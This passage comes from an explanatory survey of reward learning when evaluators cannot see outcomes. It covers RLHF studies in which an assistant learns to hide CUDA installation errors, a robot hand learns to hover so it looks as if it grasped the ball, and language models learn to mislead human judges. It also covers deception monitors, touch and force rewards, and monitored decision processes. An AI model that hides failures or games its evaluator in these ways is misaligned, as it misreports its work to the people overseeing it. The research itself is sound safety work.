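h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, hiding is advantageous unless she is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The table shows the true and apparent values of each policy for r = 1 in two situations.

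| After installing the drivers | True value, p = 0.5 | Apparent value, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | True value, p = 0.1 | Apparent value, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the assistant should try it and show any errors. But hiding the errors scores 1.0 higher with the evaluator, so the assistant hides them, which is called deceptive inflation. If the evaluator were more suspicious, with h above 0.83, the assistant would show them instead.

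When the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator rates stopping very low, because an honest stop leaves the same log as a hidden failure. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and making the evaluator less suspicious would only lead the assistant to hide errors again. At any level of suspicion h, hiding errors looks better than stopping by p[10 + h(5 + r)], because a silent attempt either visibly succeeds or leaves the same log as stopping.

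In a second example, the log hides successes rather than failures. The assistant installs the programming language Python and then a package for it, NumPy, and the default log reports only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as not trying. A verbose setting proves success but adds clutter that lowers the value to the user by 1 point. If the installation succeeds half the time, the assistant should use the default setting, but RLHF doesn't favour that choice at any level of trust. If the evaluator gives a silent log more than a 30 percent chance of meaning success, RLHF favours skipping the installation and taking the credit, and below 30 percent it favours the verbose setting.

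To check these predictions, Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of simulated evaluators. In the CUDA example, behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

### If the evaluator's belief is known

RLHF makes an avoidable mistake in these examples by treating the evaluator's judgment of a log as a judgment of what happened. An algorithm with access to her belief B could instead look for true returns G that would explain her choices given what she saw. Lang and colleagues asked how much such an algorithm could learn from unlimited feedback.

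One of their examples has three possible outcomes, two of which look alike. The robot hand can serve as an illustration, with the evaluator's belief as a matrix B:

| What she sees | Grasped | Hand in front of ball | Hand away from ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand overlaps ball | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hand and ball apart | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the true returns are G = (10, 0, 0), her estimates for the two pictures are 8 and 0. But the returns (0, 40, 0) give the same estimates, since 0.2 × 40 is also 8. Someone who valued only a hand in front of the ball would therefore make the same choices as someone who valued only a grasp. Even with a perfect model of her belief and unlimited comparisons, an algorithm couldn't distinguish the two, so it might train the hand to hover in front of the ball instead of grasping it.

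The difference between these returns, G′ = (−10, 40, 0), averages to zero under her belief in every row. The set of all such differences is the kernel of B, written ker B. Only some of them matter, because the return of an attempt must be the sum of the rewards of the states it passes through. Let Γ be the matrix that computes these sums, and im Γ the set of return functions it can produce. The *ambiguity* is the set of differences that are in both ker B and im Γ, written ker B ∩ im Γ.

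According to Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ is compatible with the feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback therefore reveals everything needed to choose a policy. Deterministic observations that make different attempts look alike always leave something in ker B, because the evaluator sees fewer kinds of record than there are kinds of attempt. The ambiguity can then vanish only if the same states also appear in other attempts that she can tell apart.

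This happens in the NumPy example. Suppose she thinks a silent log has a 90 percent chance of meaning success. From her judgments of attempts that stop at once or fail at once, the algorithm learns that failing is worth 1 point less than stopping. She can also recognise attempts where Python worked and NumPy visibly failed, so stopping after Python is worth 1 point more than those. She values the silent log at 4.5 points above stopping after Python. Since she is only 90 percent sure of success, a success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping. The algorithm can therefore work out the value of both attempts that produce the silent log, even though she can't tell them apart.

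In the CUDA example, a successful installation with normal logging and a successful one with errors suppressed leave the same log and appear in no other attempts, so the feedback reveals only their average value under her belief. The algorithm can therefore assign a very high value to suppressed errors and a low one to normal logging.

### What modelling the belief achieved

Lang and colleagues tested the approach with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, then calculated the best policy for each.

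| Task and evaluator | Truly best | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, h = 0.5 | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, h = 0.9 | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Install, default log | Stop | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Install, default log | Install, verbose log | Install, default log |

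Modelling the belief gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF gave it in none. But the theory explains only the two NumPy results. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck.

Ordinary RLHF can also, by luck, do better than an algorithm that models the human's belief correctly. In another example from Lang and colleagues, two actions look alike and are equally good, while a third is visibly better. Ordinary RLHF picks the third. The algorithm that models the belief might instead settle on a return function that fits the feedback but ranks one of the look-alike actions first. Lang and colleagues suggest that algorithms should act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback, but they leave open how to do this.

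In practice, nobody knows another person's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 bounds the resulting error in the inferred returns when the ambiguity contains only zero and the error ρ in the assumed belief matrix is small enough. The bound is ρ times the size of the true returns, times a factor that depends on B. This factor can be large when B barely distinguishes between different return functions.

The last row of the table shows that a small error in the assumed probability can change the algorithm's choice. The evaluator gives a silent log a 10 percent chance of meaning success, so she values it at 0.5 points above stopping. An algorithm that uses the correct 10 percent infers that success is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points more than stopping. If it assumes 20 percent instead, it infers 2.5. That is less than the 4 points it observes for a verbose success, so it goes back to choosing the verbose log.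 Any assumed figure above 12.5 percent has this effect.

Even the correct G has limited use for a robot. Lang and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm has access to the full state of each attempt, so it can apply G to what happened, but a robot's developers may have only the video. Feedback could teach an algorithm that a user hates salmonella, but the algorithm still couldn't detect any on a clean-looking board. Modelling the evaluator's belief helps developers discover what she values, but they still need another way to measure what happened.

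### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 4.5 lets B be any set of probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't have to reason well. But she must choose by average return, with mistakes that follow a simple formula. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Their three-action example, which we set in a kitchen earlier, goes wrong however she chooses between the two pictures.

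The proof that RLHF maximises J_obs depends on the assumption that each state always produces the same observation. With a noisy camera, one attempt can produce several pictures, and the algorithm may have a record of what happened but not of which picture the evaluator saw. It then has to use choice probabilities averaged over the pictures, and the logarithm of the average odds generally differs from the average of the log odds. The equation behind the theorem still holds for any two policies, so a policy that looks better than another but is worse shows deceptive inflation or overjustification, with or without noise.

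Noise can be less of an obstacle than a blocked view if the evaluator's beliefs are known. Suppose two outcomes, with returns of −1 and 2, each produce the matching picture two times in three and the other picture otherwise. An evaluator who initially thinks the outcomes equally likely will estimate a return of 0 from the first picture and 1 from the second. Because the two pictures lead to different beliefs, an algorithm given those beliefs can recover the true difference of 3. If the outcomes always look alike, there is only one picture, so the algorithm cannot recover the difference.

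Lang and colleagues also assume that the policy observes the full state while the evaluator doesn't. This assumption fits a software assistant better than a robot, which may have only the same camera images as its evaluator. But the proof of the theorem compares the outcomes of two policies and doesn't depend on what information they have, so the comparison still works if π* is the best policy the robot could follow with its own sensors.

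Training can favour a false appearance even when the robot doesn't know the truth. Suppose the hand's policy receives only the evaluator's video. When it tries to grasp the ball, it succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise visibly knocks the ball away. If the evaluator estimates 8 for each apparent grasp and 0 for each visible miss, trying to grasp averages 5.6, while hovering in front of the ball gets 8 every time. The true averages are 7 for trying to grasp and 0 for hovering, but the algorithm uses only the evaluator's estimates, so it makes hovering more common. The CUDA assistant doesn't need to know the outcome either, since it decides to suppress error messages before the installation succeeds or fails.

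Better information allows a robot to behave more selectively. A robot that could feel which peaches it had bruised could turn only those bruises away from the camera. With only the camera, it would have to treat peaches that look alike the same way. If a system knows more than its evaluator, the evaluator could also ask it what happened, which is a separate problem.

### Beliefs about features

An evaluator is unlikely to assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about *features*, such as whether the ball is in the hand or whether a program works. For an attempt s, λ(s) lists how strongly each feature is present, and for an observation o, ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. If w holds the value of each feature,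 the true return is λ(s) · w and the evaluator's estimate is ε(o) · w.

The ambiguity disappears if the feature list of every possible attempt is a weighted sum of the lists the evaluator attributes to the observations she judges. In one example, an evaluator judges short pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her feedback carries no information about how she values flaws, and an algorithm could infer that she likes them. Adding a piece of code with a flaw she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other flaw. In this example she misread evidence that was fully in view, and her mistake does not harm the inference as long as the algorithm accounts for it.

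This suggests showing a robot's evaluators some attempts where the damage is obvious. A person can reveal how much she minds crushing by judging videos of visibly crushed pastries, but not by judging only pastries that look intact. Whether her judgments also show how much she minds slight crushing would depend on the choice of features.

Lang and Forré also revisit the 2017 hand in a world of two by two squares. The hand can move or press, and the user wants it to press while it is on the same square as a button. The evaluator watches from below, so she sees each press but can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. If the algorithm considers every possible reward for pressing, ambiguity remains, because a reward of +1 in one arrangement and −1 in the same arrangement upside down would cancel out in all her estimates. The algorithm can remove this ambiguity by using prior knowledge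 about her values, namely that she doesn't care which way up the scene is.

Lang and Forré prove that the algorithm can use a larger model instead of her exact list of features, provided the larger model can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that her own model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the internal features of large pretrained AI models, because researchers have found many human concepts in those features using simple linear calculations. They did not test this idea. A larger model can represent more beliefs, but it is at least as ambiguous as the model it replaces, so making it larger can also make the problem harder.

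### People misled by trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a language model's answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers. Although nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, RLHF made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the QuALITY question-answering test and by 18.3% on the APPS programming test.

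These participants could see the answers and mainly lacked time, so a longer look or some help might have exposed many of the errors. Lang and Forré describe an experiment closer to a hidden outcome, in which a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the 2017 robot hand experiment, the evaluators were human and lacked some of the evidence, but OpenAI didn't report how often the hand fooled them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for any estimate of how often a robot would mislead the people who judge its videos.

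People can also misjudge an interaction they see in full because they fail to predict its later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem that Lang and colleagues study. For example, an evaluator who watches a robot drop an apple may approve because she doesn't expect it to have a bruise the next day. Having her judge later might help, but a better camera angle wouldn't.

Li and colleagues object that developers can't write down an evaluator's possible beliefs for open-ended tasks. They leave the evaluator's view as it is and train a second model, a monitor, to search the full record of what the agent did for signs of deception. A separate verifier checks each case the monitor flags, and confirmed cases reduce the agent's reward. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent does best by being honest if the expected penalty for deception exceeds what it gains from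 the evaluator's errors. The result still holds with some verifier errors if the penalty is large enough. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative.

The monitor has an advantage over the evaluator because it can use recorded evidence that she didn't look at. A robot's full record contains its camera images, commands and joint positions, which might have been enough to reveal the false grasp of 2017. The record doesn't show the salmonella on a cutting board, and it may not show how hard the gripper squeezed unless the robot has force sensors.

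## Adding touch and other sensors to the reward

A force sensor on the gripper can record how hard a robot squeezed a peach, but whether the robot becomes gentler depends on where its developers send the reading. If only the policy receives it, the robot can sense how hard it is squeezing, but an appearance-based reward still gives a bruised peach and a sound one the same score. The robot might even learn to grip harder, because the camera can detect a dropped peach and the sensor helps the robot find a force at which peaches never slip. If only the reward receives the reading, hard squeezing lowers the score. The robot can then learn a lighter grip for peaches in general, but it can adjust to the peach it is holding only if the policy receives the reading too.

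### Touch for the policy

Most experiments with touch sensors give their readings to the policy rather than using them in the reward. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained a robot arm to imitate successful demonstrations, with and without touch sensors on its fingers. Without a wrist camera, touch clearly helped the robot finish tasks with hidden contact, raising success from 22 to 82 percent at pulling a marker out of an opaque bag and from 22 to 72 percent at wiping a whiteboard. It made no difference to placing a rigid block. Moving a sponge was the only task where deforming the object counted as failure. Success there rose from 76 to 88 percent, but with 25 attempts with touch and 25 without, the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that touch made the robot gentler is weak. The policy also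 received touch readings in the soft-object benchmark from Jing and colleagues, where only the evaluator measured deformation.

A policy also needs a way to act on force readings. *In-the-Wild Compliant Manipulation with UMI-FT* (Choi, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whiteboard wiping, where too little force leaves marks and too much can damage the board. A policy with camera images alone succeeded in 16 percent of attempts, and one that also had force readings and could regulate its grip succeeded in 28 percent. Success rose to 92 percent when a fast controller also let the arm yield like a spring.

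Those robots could learn gentleness only from their demonstrators, but in reinforcement learning the reward has to encourage it. *HydroShear* (2026) first trains a simulated robot to insert objects without penalizing contact force, then adds a small force penalty and continues training. For pulling a drawer, it uses a separate penalty for gripping too hard.

### A reward learned from touch

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on touch alone in *TaRL*. A sensor on each finger produces a deformation map, which records how far each point on the sensor's surface has moved in three directions. The model takes up to 16 pairs of maps from the attempt so far and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses ReWiND's design, with touch in place of video.

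As in ReWiND, the target rises with elapsed time in a successful recording and falls in a rewound one. TaRL also learns from failed attempts, for which the target is 0 throughout, even for the part before anything went wrong. The score for an early grasp therefore stays low if successful and failed attempts feel the same at that point. The policy then trains on

R_total = R_task + α r_touch + β r_vision,

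where α and β are fixed weights and r_vision comes from ReWiND.

In simulation, R_task rewarded reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object, but not a stable grip or precise contact. Adding the touch reward without the visual one raised success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 percent. The policy had the simulator's state as input but no touch, so the improvement came from the reward. The touch reward still helped when the policy also had touch as input. A handwritten reward for holding the nut worked less well because it didn't distinguish good behaviour from bad once the robot had a grip.

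On a real robot, the policies learned from 180 recorded attempts that a person had labelled as successes or failures. Adding the touch reward to those labels raised the success rate for picking up a cube from 37 to 97 percent. The success rate rose by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg, but by only 10 for inserting it.

Touch and vision were useful at different moments. In a successful gear assembly, the visual score rose quickly and levelled off once the gripper reached the object, while the touch score kept rising until the gear was in place. The touch score also transferred better to new object positions. At new positions, the gap between ReWiND's scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, even though ReWiND had trained on several positions. Using both rewards sped up learning on the three tasks tested and substantially raised success at peg insertion. The progress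 model in *What to Attend, What to Keep* (Shahidzadeh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses both senses, and it detected slips with 87 percent less delay than existing progress models fine-tuned for the task.

### How a touch reward can lose force

Before TaRL scores a sequence, it divides every map by the largest reading in that sequence. Suppose a gentle grip moves the sensor's surface by 0.1 and then 0.2 millimetres, and a crushing grip moves it by 0.5 and then 1.0. Both sequences become 0.5 and 1, so both get the same score. The division helps the model transfer to objects that need different forces. A model trained on placing boxes also worked for cans without retraining.

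A crushing grip might still leave a different pattern, for example by spreading the contact over a wider area. But the labels record only whether the task succeeded. If a crushed pastry reaches the basket and the labeller counts that as a success, its last frame gets a target of 1. Wu, Chang and colleagues measured task success, not damage, so their results don't show whether the robot gripped more gently.

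Unlike the salmonella on the cutting board, the force is recorded by the sensor and then discarded by the software. Developers could keep the largest force reading as a separate input and label damaged objects as failures, without changing the hardware.

Another approach compares the robot's forces with an expert's. In *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on combined sequences of motion and touch from expert demonstrations, and gave higher rewards to plans that resembled those demonstrations. They measured how far the force deviated from the expert's, using the deformation of the touch sensors as a stand-in for force.

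| Training for cucumber peeling | Success | Force deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 75% | 2.04 |
| Reward alone | 80% | 2.89 |
| Reward and correction towards expert examples | 85% | 0.51 |

Each row covers 20 attempts, so the first two success rates differ by a single attempt. But after training with the reward alone, the force was further from the expert's than before. It came close to the expert's only when the team also corrected failed attempts directly, so a reward that uses touch doesn't guarantee better control of force.

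### Vision first, then touch

Adding scores together can also let one sense dominate the other. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes ViTaL, a system that keeps the two scores separate and improves a policy's choices without retraining it. The policy proposes ten action sequences, and a learned model predicts what the cameras and touch sensor would record for each. Robometer scores the predicted images, and the system keeps the highest-scoring sequence. It then adjusts the first eight steps to raise a touch score while staying close to the original sequence.

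The touch score measures how well the predicted touch reading matches a phrase, much as CLIP compares a picture with a caption. While the robot carries liquid in a dropper, the phrase is "grasp lightly". Once the visual score passes 0.7, the phrase changes to "grasp heavily" for 40 steps so that the robot releases the liquid. Because the visual score triggers this change, a misread image could make the robot squeeze at the wrong time.

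Across wiping, insertion and liquid transfer, ViTaL raised success by 51 percent over the original policy and by at least 33 percent over steering with one sense. It also beat steering by a plain sum of the two normalised scores by at least 20 percent. With the sum, the visual score could dominate, and the robot chose plans that headed for the right place but spilled the liquid or left marks on the board. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the scores, because steering by the sum only allowed the robot to pick one of the ten candidate plans, while ViTaL could also adjust the plan it picked.

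### When a good picture outweighs a damaging force

Suppose that peaches bruise when the gripper's fingers press with more than 8 newtons. A grip of 7 newtons gets 80 percent of the peaches into the basket, and this share rises linearly to 100 percent at 10 newtons. The visual score is 1 for a peach in the basket and 0 otherwise. The force penalty is the one Ma (2026) used in *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting*, in a simulation with the same 8-newton limit. When both fingers press with force F, the penalty is ((F − 8)/8)² above the limit and zero below it.

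| | 7 newtons | 10 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| Average visual score | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Force penalty | 0 | 0.06 |
| Visual score minus penalty | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Unbruised peaches in the basket | 80% | 0% |

Training on the difference favours the grip that bruises every peach. Increasing the penalty doesn't bring the grip down to the limit, because the squared penalty rises so slowly just above the limit that a slightly tighter grip always increases the reward. If developers multiply the penalty by w, the grip with the highest reward for w above about 1.07 exceeds the limit by 32/(15w) newtons. With w = 4, the robot grips with about 8.5 newtons and still bruises every peach.

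A penalty proportional to the excess force avoids this if it subtracts more than a fifteenth of a point per newton. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) includes a proportional penalty and sets the target force at least 1 newton below the threshold. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) keeps a squared penalty but starts it below the limit. Either approach can work, but the necessary weight depends on how much extra force raises the visual score, which may differ between a dry peach and a wet one.

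A hard limit removes that dependence. The developers look for the highest visual score among policies that never grip harder than 8 newtons, or that do so in at most a set share of attempts. The best permitted grip is then exactly 8 newtons, which gets 87 percent of the peaches into the basket unbruised.

A weighted sum suits things the user would trade against each other, such as a few seconds against a little energy. A limit suits damage that no visual success makes up for, provided the developers know roughly where the damage begins. Developers can also use both, with a mild penalty for force below the limit.

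A limit on grip force can make a task impossible. Two fingers can hold a box only if 2μF is at least its weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction and F is the force from each finger. A half-kilogram box with μ = 0.3 needs about 8.2 newtons from each finger, so a robot limited to 8 newtons cannot lift it. If force were instead one term in a weighted sum, the robot would probably lift the box and exceed the limit.

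### Enforcing a limit

Writing a limit into the training objective doesn't ensure that the robot obeys it. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning can't guarantee that a robot stays within its physical limits during or after training. Developers can also stop the robot when it crosses a limit. Choi and colleagues enforced thresholds of 25 newtons in the gripping direction and 20 in the others, whether or not the policy received force readings.

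Ending an attempt when a robot breaks a limit can give the robot a reason to break it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a method that shrinks the reward in proportion to the probability of ending the attempt. Suppose a step earns 0.2 for the task and loses 0.5 for using too much power, a total of −0.3. If a violation makes the end certain, the total becomes 0, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. The paper solves this by making every reward term zero or positive, for instance by rewarding low power use.

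*OmniTacTune* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot with a reward that added visual progress to a bonus for firm contact. It also set a limit on touch, and crossing that limit brought a large negative reward and a reset. Within 40 to 80 minutes of practice, success rates on four tasks rose from 5–40 percent to 85–100 percent. The robot could therefore learn with the limit in place, but the success rates don't measure how often it crossed the limit during practice.

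Ma tested four controllers, all using touch, and counted how often each violated a force limit. A simulated arm had to lift rigid boxes by 10 centimetres without either finger exceeding 8 newtons. Two of the controllers were learned policies trained on a reward for height minus the squared force penalty, one using attempts predicted by a learned model and the other using recordings. A third, simpler controller adjusted the grip towards 5 newtons. The fourth added a model to predict the results of up to nine small variations in the action, and rejected any expected to exceed the limit.

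| Method | Lifted, familiar conditions | Lifted within limit | Lifted, heavier or more slippery boxes | Lifted within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from predicted attempts | 83% | 28% | 50% | 1% |
| Learned from recordings | 82% | 36% | 61% | 18% |
| Force feedback | 100% | 73% | 97% | 60% |
| Force feedback with predicted limit | 100% | 93% | 68% | 56% |

Training on predicted attempts raised the starting policy's overall lifting rate from 29 to 62 percent. But the rate of lifts within the limit rose by only 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.9 to 6.4. This is consistent with height outweighing the force penalty, though Ma didn't test other weights.

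The predicted limit helped in familiar conditions, but across all conditions the gain was 3.9 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 11.7. The improvement also appeared while a fixed script lowered the box, after the controllers had finished. A separate guard that opened the gripper at 7.25 newtons rarely triggered and changed no outcomes. It can't undo a force peak that has already happened. The margin meant to cover the prediction model's errors 90 percent of the time was between 6.9 and 8.7 newtons, and subtracting that from an 8-newton limit would leave almost no force for lifting.

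### What each sensor leaves hidden

Adding a sensor can lower the minimum error of a reward, or leave it unchanged:

E[Var(R | image, touch)] ≤ E[Var(R | image)].

Adding a sensor lowers the error only if its readings help distinguish good outcomes from bad ones among attempts that look alike on camera. Similarly, the extra cameras in RRM-Bench-1K could help only where some view showed the result.

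A force sensor in the wrist can miss a crushing grip, as Chen and colleagues note, because it measures the total force on the hand, and the two sides of a squeeze cancel out. *OmniUMI* (2026) notes that most robot learning systems don't measure grip force and use the gripper's opening instead. But once a hard object has stopped the fingers, the opening stays the same however hard they press. Choi and colleagues put a sensor on each finger. If one finger presses inwards with 12 newtons and the other with 10, the difference shows an outside force of 2 newtons and the average shows a grip of 11.

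Touch pads register contact only where they cover the finger, and they register nothing after the robot lets go, so they miss an apple hitting the bottom of the bin. A contact microphone picks up the moment of contact but is poor at tracking steady pressure. Choi and colleagues' wiping policy with a microphone failed in all 25 attempts, most often because it pressed too hard. Even an accurate force reading doesn't measure damage, as Ma points out. The same squeeze might bruise a peach and leave an apple unharmed, and a force reading wouldn't reveal a crack that was already inside a bearing.

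A touch sensor could confirm that the sponge pressed firmly into every groove of the cutting board, as long as the robot can't alter the sensor. That might rule out a careless wipe. But force sensors can't detect salmonella, and a sponge soaked in water can feel the same as one soaked in disinfectant.

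## Learning from occasional tests of the hidden outcome

A laboratory culture can detect salmonella that cameras and force sensors miss, but few users would pay to have every cutting board tested. A machinist can saw a bearing in half to look for cracks, but this ruins the bearing. An orchard can set some apples aside and look for bruises the next day. Each of these checks gives the true reward for one attempt, and a robot can often learn from surprisingly few of them if its developers choose well which attempts to test.

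### Separating the loss from the feedback

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that the learner sees how well each action turned out. Partial monitoring drops this assumption. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version in which a game consists of two tables. One gives the loss from each action under each possible outcome, and the other gives the signal that the learner receives. In every round the learner picks an action, the environment picks an outcome, and the learner suffers the loss but sees only the signal. The learner knows both tables, so it knows what loss each outcome would cause, but it may not know which loss it suffered.

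*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does about as well on average as if it had known the best action from the start. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average gap between the learner and the best action doesn't shrink to zero, however many rounds it plays.

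Suppose a cleaning robot can wipe a board or disinfect it, and the board looks clean either way. On some boards wiping is enough, and on others it leaves salmonella in the grooves. The robot may also be able to swab a board before disinfecting it, which shows whether wiping would have been enough. The losses are:

| Action | Wiping is enough | Wiping leaves salmonella |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe | 0 | 1 |
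| Disinfect | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Swab, then disinfect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let p be the share of boards on which wiping leaves salmonella. Wiping then has an average loss of p, so it is the better method if p is below 0.2.

Without the swab, the robot gets the same signal every time, so it learns nothing about p however many boards it handles, and it has to behave the same way whatever p is. If it disinfects a fraction f of the boards, its regret is 0.2fT when p = 0 and 0.8(1 − f)T when p = 1. The best compromise is f = 0.8, which still loses 0.16 per board in both cases.

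With the swab, the robot can count each positive result as 0.8 and each negative one as −0.2. The average is 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2, which is exactly how much worse wiping is than disinfecting. The general condition, *global observability*, requires that this kind of scoring be possible for every pair of actions i and j. There must be a number v for each signal of each action such that, for every outcome x,

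loss(i, x) − loss(j, x) = Σₖ vₖ(signal of action k under x).

Without the swab, the right side is the same for both outcomes, but the left side is −0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, so no numbers can make the two sides equal in both cases.

The signals don't have to reveal the loss directly. In an example from Bartók and colleagues, a seller learns only whether a buyer accepted the offered price, not the highest price the buyer would have paid. The seller can still compare prices by trying different ones.

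How fast the robot learns depends on a stricter condition, *local observability*. Roughly, it must be possible to compare two actions that are tied for best by using only signals from actions that are equally good at that point. Wiping and disinfecting tie at p = 0.2, where both lose 0.2 per board. Swabbing loses 0.5, so a robot that wants to compare the two methods has to do something it knows to be worse than either. Bartók and colleagues show that the worst-case regret can grow in only four ways:

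| Class | Regret after T boards | Increase if T grows a thousandfold | Cleaning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | None | Disinfecting costs nothing |
| Easy | About √T | 32 times | The swab costs nothing |
| Hard | About T^(2/3) | 100 times | The swab has a cost |
| Hopeless | Proportional to T | 1,000 times | There is no swab |

Their result for outcomes chosen by an adversary left out some games, including those in which two actions always have equal losses. Disinfecting with a free swab and disinfecting without one would be two such actions. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) finds the same last three rates in a broader class of games with linear losses.

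### The price of a test

A short calculation shows where the T^(2/3) comes from. If the robot swabs N boards at an extra cost of c each, it learns p to within about 1/√N. It may then still choose the wrong method, but only if the two are nearly tied, so the mistake costs at most about 1/√N per board. The total is roughly

cN + T/√N,

which is smallest when N is proportional to (T/c)^(2/3). Regret then grows as c^(1/3)T^(2/3), and Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. With a thousand times as many boards, the robot needs only a hundred times as many swabs. A swab that costs eight times as much only doubles the regret.

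The worst case is a near tie between methods, and many real choices are easier. In the original cutting board example, wiping made 20 percent of boards safe and disinfecting made 95 percent safe. Ten laboratory tests of each method would favor the wrong method about one time in 800, even after allowing for the extra cost of disinfecting.

*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) shows that a learner who pays to observe each reward loses nothing by doing all its testing first and then stopping. The paper assumes a fixed list of actions, each with a fixed distribution of rewards. A robot in training doesn't fit this setting well, because it can discover new methods, such as diluting the disinfectant, after the tests have ended. Its developers need to keep testing for as long as its behaviour can change.

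### Rewards that exist but go unseen

Partial monitoring treats each round separately, but a robot's actions also affect what happens next and whether anyone can check the result. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while nobody is home, it gets no penalty, but the spill is just as bad.

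Their framework, the Mon-MDP, models these two facts separately. The environment produces a reward for every action. A separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the robot sees that reward or receives a marker meaning "unobserved". The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own rewards, such as a penalty for each inspection. The robot's goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it never sees.

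If a robot treats the missing reward from an unscored attempt as zero, it can seem to escape penalties by avoiding inspection. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared this rule with two others in a simulation where a robot waters plants and can request an inspection, at a penalty, to see its reward. The robot that counted missing rewards as zero instead kept requesting inspection at every step. A robot that learned only from inspected steps requested inspection whenever it watered a plant. A third robot, which trained a model on the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions for the rest, soon stopped requesting inspections and came close to the best possible result.

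With a finite number of states and actions, such a robot will eventually find the best policy if it keeps revisiting every situation, can sometimes see the reward for every action, and never sees a false reward. This guarantee assumes that only the rewards are hidden, so the robot must also be able to tell situations apart. The cutting-board task can meet this requirement even though the bacteria are invisible, because the robot knows whether it wiped or disinfected. It can then learn the average result of each method and treat the differences between boards as chance.

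Standard exploration methods may never lead the robot to give up reward for a test. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning they assume an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin at the far end, and a button that the robot must give up reward to press before it can see what a coin is worth. An optimistic robot assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button, and it never corrects the assumption because it never sees the reward. The paper's algorithm instead sends the robot, at intervals, to whichever combination of situation and action it has tried least, including those that require giving up reward for a test. It does this less often as the robot gains experience.

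*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for cases where some rewards can never be seen. The robot tries for a while to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about any it still hasn't seen. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold and another to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the robot can never observe which, so it takes the gold. On 48 test problems, this algorithm did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and about as well on the rest. The number of steps it needs grows in inverse proportion to ρ, the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all, and the paper shows that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

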